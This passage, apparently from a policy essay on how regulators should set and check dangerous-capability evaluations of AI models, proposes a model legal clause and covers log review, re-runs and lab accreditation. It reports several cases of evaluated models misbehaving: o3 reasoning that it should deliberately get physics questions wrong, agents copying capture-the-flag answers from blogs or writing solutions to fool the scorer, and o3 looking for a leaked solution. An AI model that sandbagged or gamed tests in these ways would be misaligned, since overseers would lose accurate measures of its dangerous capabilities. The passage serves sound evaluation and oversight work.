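The last objection is that binding rules would keep test methods from changing. Arnav replies that Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997, has updated its tests repeatedly. It documents the changes and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Some stability is also useful, because a test that changed every month couldn't show progress from one year to the next.

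### A model clause

Comparisons and danger thresholds call for different conditions, so the draft below has a uniform run for comparisons and a high-effort run for danger thresholds, much as SPEC has base and peak results. Numbers in brackets are placeholders, and a separate Schedule holds the values that will need regular updating.

1. A developer that ranks its model against another must report a uniform run. A developer that claims a model stays below a danger threshold, or is no more dangerous than an earlier model, must report a high-effort run. For a comparison with an earlier model, it must test both models in this way.
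2. In a uniform run, the tester uses the prompts, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and scoring method in the Schedule for every model, with each developer's published default sampling settings. The tester first checks on practice items that the scoring method reads each model's answers correctly.
3. In a high-effort run, the tester matches or exceeds the skills, tools and access of the misuse actors described in the Schedule. The tester tunes the prompts and scaffold on separate items and turns off safeguards where possible.
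4. The tester starts the high-effort run at the minimum token budget in the Schedule, and doubles it until two successive doublings each add less than [2] percentage points.
5. The developer may claim that the model stays below the threshold only if the tester has met paragraph 4 and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, plus [5] points, is below the threshold.
6. The developer must report every completed run, the score at each budget, the share of attempts that ran out of tokens, and the score with cheating counted as failure and as success. Paragraph 5 applies to the higher of these two scores.
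7. The developer must explain why it believes that stronger elicitation would not take the model past the threshold. The regulator may reject the claim if the explanation is inadequate.

The rule needs both paragraphs 4 and 5. When the threshold is 50%, a model given 500 independent attempts would need to score about 40% or less to meet paragraph 5. With 2,000 attempts, it could score up to about 43% because the interval would be narrower. The invented model scored 38% at 2 million tokens, which would meet paragraph 5, but its score was still rising too fast to meet paragraph 4.

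A developer that runs out of money before the curve levels off doesn't break the rule, but it can't claim that the model stays below the threshold. Other parts of the law would set the safeguards it then needs. Paragraph 7, adapted from Barnett and Thiergart, is meant to catch a poor scaffold that makes the curve level off early. Unlike their version, the draft treats an inadequate explanation as a reason to reject the claim and doesn't automatically halt development.

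Paragraph 3 allows more help than a typical benchmark. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that people can clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs by hand in a small test but not across hundreds of tasks. It also argues that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. A threshold of 50% success is an average, so testing it takes many attempts. If the threshold were a single successful attack on a particular kind of network, a few well-supported attempts could show that the model had crossed it. A few failures, however, would not show that the model would always fail.

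The draft avoids the word "safe". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the UK Institute's view that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. A developer that complies with all seven paragraphs can claim only that its model stayed below a stated threshold on stated tasks.

### Who sets the values

Schuett and colleagues suggest choosing who specifies a requirement based on expertise, speed of updating, incentives, and whether a higher authority can oversee the work. For the draft clause, these criteria favour dividing the job among four parties. The legislature would enact the seven paragraphs, which should change rarely. A regulator would issue the Schedule, because it can act faster than a legislature and can refuse values that suit only the industry. A public testing institute would propose the token budgets and describe the misuse actors, based on its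 own measurements. Developers would choose the methods for the high-effort run, since they know their models best.

Another option is to give the Schedule to a specialised non-profit body. Brundage and colleagues propose one for auditing standards, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US companies. The government would approve its standards, and its board would have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. Such a body could compete better for technical staff by paying more than a government agency, but it would take time to set up.

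Researchers could help by establishing what counts as good practice. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, help build a consensus on what "state of the art" means in the EU's AI Act. It also calls for independent estimates of what evaluations cost. A regulator would need these estimates to set affordable minimum requirements.

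The regulator should publish the Schedule so that outsiders can tell whether a developer followed it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not released it.

### Revision and waivers

Reviewing the Schedule every six months would be reasonable, given how quickly useful token budgets have grown. Fixed dates would ensure that somebody does this even if nothing prompts it. Some events should also trigger an earlier review. One is a published technique that raises an already tested model's score by more than 5 points, because that would use up the whole safety margin. Another is a jump in the share of uniform runs that end because the model ran out of tokens.

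Choosing these triggers will involve some guesswork. In its list of open research questions, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked which advances in prompts, scaffolds and further training should lead to a new evaluation of a released model, and how to detect those advances reliably.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. A claim about a danger threshold could likewise lapse if a new technique used up its safety margin, or if the developer published the weights of a model it had tested only as a hosted service. When a new Schedule is issued, uniform runs under the old one could remain valid as historical records, labelled with their edition. Testers would then run several older models under the new edition to make the two sets of scores comparable.

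A waiver would be appropriate when a tester can't follow the Schedule or when following it would misrepresent the model. For example, an interface may not allow the required setting, or the standard scoring program may misread a model's answers on practice items. In the second case, the tester would report both the standard result and the corrected one, so readers could see how much the waiver changed the result.

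Waivers from the high-effort run should be much rarer. A developer of a small model that fails even the easiest tasks could reasonably ask to skip the repeated doubling. But a broken scaffold would also produce a score of zero, so the developer should first have to show that a stronger model succeeds with the same setup.

As with appliances, the regulator should also be able to order different test conditions on its own initiative, because no developer would seek a waiver from conditions that understate its model's dangerous capabilities. Outside researchers should be able to request different conditions when they have evidence that a model's score is too low.

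## Checking that an evaluation met the rule

When a developer claims that an evaluation met such a rule, the regulator has to decide whether to accept the claim. The easiest check is to read the report. The regulator can then compare the report with the configuration files and logs, read a sample of transcripts, re-run part of the test, and see whether another laboratory gets the same result.

Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 100 of 400 attempts at a set of cyber tasks, or 25%, far below a danger threshold of 50%. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the other 300 attempts failed because the model was too weak or because something went wrong with the test.

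### What the report has to contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement.

Three of the criteria concern elicitation. The report must state which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and what the testers did to bring out the model's full abilities. The table shows what the third criterion requires.

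| Condition | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A brief description | How the testers designed them, with examples if possible |
| Sampling | The strategy, such as taking the best of several responses | Settings such as temperature |
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model had any; for agents, a description | Much more detail |
| Further training | A description, if the testers did any | The dataset |
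| Limits on tokens or time | Nothing | The maximum allowed |

A report can therefore meet the minimum without stating its token budget. Readers could not check such a report against the draft clause, so a binding rule based on STREAM should require everyone to report the limits and sampling settings.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can fully meet the standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to see the flaws. Developers can keep hazardous details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

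McCaslin and colleagues tried their criteria on several existing reports, mainly to make the wording clear and the scoring consistent. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured missing information on a much larger scale, though with a different checklist. An evaluation card brings together what is publicly known about a benchmark, a model and a test run. The researchers built cards from about 102,000 published results and looked for the few settings needed to repeat each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The cap on response length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were missing every time.

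In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside evaluator reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

These figures may overstate the problem because many of the results came from leaderboards and automatic conversion, which can miss settings that a developer published elsewhere. But McFadyen and colleagues' smaller survey also found that most sources gave no token budget.

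### Configuration files and item-level results

The configuration files contain the prompts, the scaffold's settings and the limits the software actually applied. A checker compares these files with the report, and compares the prompts with the test items. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent that was supplied with the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. The agent's worked examples included real test items. The researchers noticed this only after evaluating the agent, and removed the results from their analysis.

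The developer should also submit its results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that everyone who publishes a benchmark score should do this. An item-level record contains the original item, the input the model received, the settings, the response and its score. With records for all 400 attempts, the regulator could recompute the 25%, see whether the developer had left out any tasks, and find responses that the scoring program had misread. The paper describes an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, built to show that such records are practical.

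These data can also reveal a faulty test. The researchers analysed 1,000 deduction questions about which animal another animal fears. Based on how models performed, the questions fell into three groups that closely matched the correct answers. "Sheep" was the answer to every question in one group, and "wolf" was the answer to nearly every question in another. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name, which was not visible in the overall score.

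Publishing test items makes it easier for developers to train on them. The paper suggests verified access or delayed release. A regulator could also receive the data in confidence. The extra work should be modest because the tester already has the responses and only needs to convert and check them.

### What the logs reveal

A log records the inputs to an agent's run, each step the agent took and the outputs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and compared their findings with reports from METR, AISI and others. The paper lists many problems that can't be seen from the score alone.

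Some of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug caused METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. Models also refuse tasks openly or stop working on them, and testers count both as failures. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because it would be penalized for doing too well.

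Other problems inflate the score. Agents found the answers to capture-the-flag tasks on blogs and returned solutions written to satisfy the scorer. Logs can also show cheating that had no effect on the score. For example, o3 looked for a leaked solution but didn't find one.

Kirgis and colleagues also studied an airline customer-service test from TAU-bench, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. This measure is especially sensitive to faults in the test because one failed attempt is enough to fail a task. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led testers to underestimate the leading agents' scores on this measure by nearly 50%.

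### Telling a weak model from a failed run

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through a case much like the invented one. They ran a model ten times on each of the 40 security tasks in Cybench, and it scored unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so it couldn't measure how much refusals had lowered the score.

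A checker can use a table like this one to classify failed runs.

| In the transcript | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A command or tool is missing | Faulty environment | Run a known solution in the same environment |
| The model declines a step or stops without explanation | Refusal | Repeat with fewer safeguards |
| The run ends in the middle of useful work | Limit too low | Repeat with a higher limit |
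| The answer is right but scores zero | Faulty scoring | Mark it by hand |
| The tools work, but the model's approaches keep failing | Weak model, or poor elicitation | Try a better prompt or scaffold, or further training |

A check can reasonably start with the environment, because a fault there can affect every run. But a tool error doesn't prove the environment is faulty, since the model may have misused a working tool. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents that corrected a tool or instruction error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, so recovering from errors may be part of the ability being tested.

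Suppose the regulator reads a random 60 of the 300 failed transcripts and finds nine refusals and six runs with broken tools. That is 25% of the sample, which suggests that about 75 of the 300 failures had such a fault. If the model would have failed all 75 anyway, its true score is still 25%. If it would have succeeded in all of them, its true score is 44%. Because of sampling error, the number of faulty runs could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 105, and with 105 the score could be as high as 51%. The regulator therefore can't yet accept that the model scores below 50%. The developer should fix the faults and repeat the affected runs.

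A random sample works well for estimates like this but can easily miss rare events. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing no cheating. Dubois and colleagues suggest also choosing transcripts that look unusual, such as successes after very few steps, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

A second language model can scan every transcript and flag suspicious ones for people to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an earlier project in which such a scanner raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents. Scanners make mistakes, so the checker should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

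### Re-running part of the test

The logs come from the developer, so the regulator should also repeat some of the runs itself. Suppose the 400 attempts covered 80 tasks, with five attempts at each. The regulator picks 20 tasks at random, makes five attempts at each, and compares its score with the developer's score on the same 20 tasks. If attempts vary as much as the earlier error-bar example assumed, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 points either way, so the check would expose a badly misreported score but not a small discrepancy. At $10 an attempt, the check costs $1,000.

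An exact repeat can't show that the original test did enough to elicit the model's capabilities. To check this, the regulator should change the conditions that may have held the model back, for example by doubling the token budget for failed runs that hit the limit. It should also repeat those runs at the original budget as a control, because some would succeed on a second attempt anyway. If it repeats 40 runs at each budget, and three succeed at the original budget and 13 at the doubled one, it can attribute about ten of the 13 successes to the larger budget.

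### What each level of access allows

These checks need different kinds of access to the model. Definitions vary, but evaluators commonly distinguish three levels.

| Access | What the checker gets | What it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send prompts and read responses | Re-runs with other prompts, scaffolds and budgets | Abilities hidden behind refusals; whether this is the version the developer tested |
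| Grey-box | Some extras, such as unedited reasoning, fewer safeguards or a training service | Checks for refusals and stated intentions; some further training | The model's internal activity |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity | Any further training; editing internal activity; control over number format and batch size | Abilities that no available method brings out |

In the experiments with hidden abilities, training recovered what prompting missed, so an outsider with only black-box access can't make a strong claim that a model lacks an ability. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, cites evaluation awareness as another reason for white-box access.

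Even with white-box access, a checker can't tell whether the developer ran a test ten times and reported only the lowest score. Finding out requires the developer's records, such as its complete run logs and computing bills. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. It also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

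On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR reports that outside evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

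Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access. The point in its title is sound. An evaluator could spend three days at a company with full access to its systems and report no problems, but readers would learn little unless they knew what the evaluator had looked for and whether the search was likely to find it.

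Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is to design each assessment to test the developer's safety claims. Apollo is one of the four assessors OpenAI signed agreements with, so it has an interest in how this system develops, but the idea suits the draft clause well. If a developer claims that its model's score has levelled off below 50%, an evaluator can double the budget again or try a different scaffold. The claim becomes more credible if the score stays below 50% and is disproved if it doesn't.

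### Comparing and accrediting laboratories

Two laboratories can also test the same model independently, but this rarely happens in public. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 52% differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold does not adjust for chance, so some of these differences may be noise.

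Laboratories in other fields have a standard way to allow for chance. They divide the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ are the half-widths of their 95% intervals. A value between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. If one laboratory reports 60% plus or minus 4 points and another reports 52% plus or minus 5, E is 8/6.4, or 1.25, so they disagree. They can then exchange configuration files and change one setting at a time until they find the cause. Member institutes of the International Network have run joint testing exercises since 2024, which give them a chance to find such differences before a regulator depends on their scores.

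Comparisons of this kind are part of accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. Among other things, the laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where possible, compare its performance with other laboratories'. It must also validate any method it has developed or modified by showing that it suits its intended use.

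A laboratory using a standard method normally has to show only that it can carry out the method properly. Whoever prescribed the method is responsible for choosing the right one. An accredited AI laboratory could therefore apply a prescribed token budget exactly and report a precise score, even if the budget was far too small. Other accredited laboratories would get the same score, and their agreement would make it look more reliable. Similarly, a competent laboratory could have accurately measured the energy use of empty vacuum cleaners, but the EU's energy label would still have depended on the wrong test.
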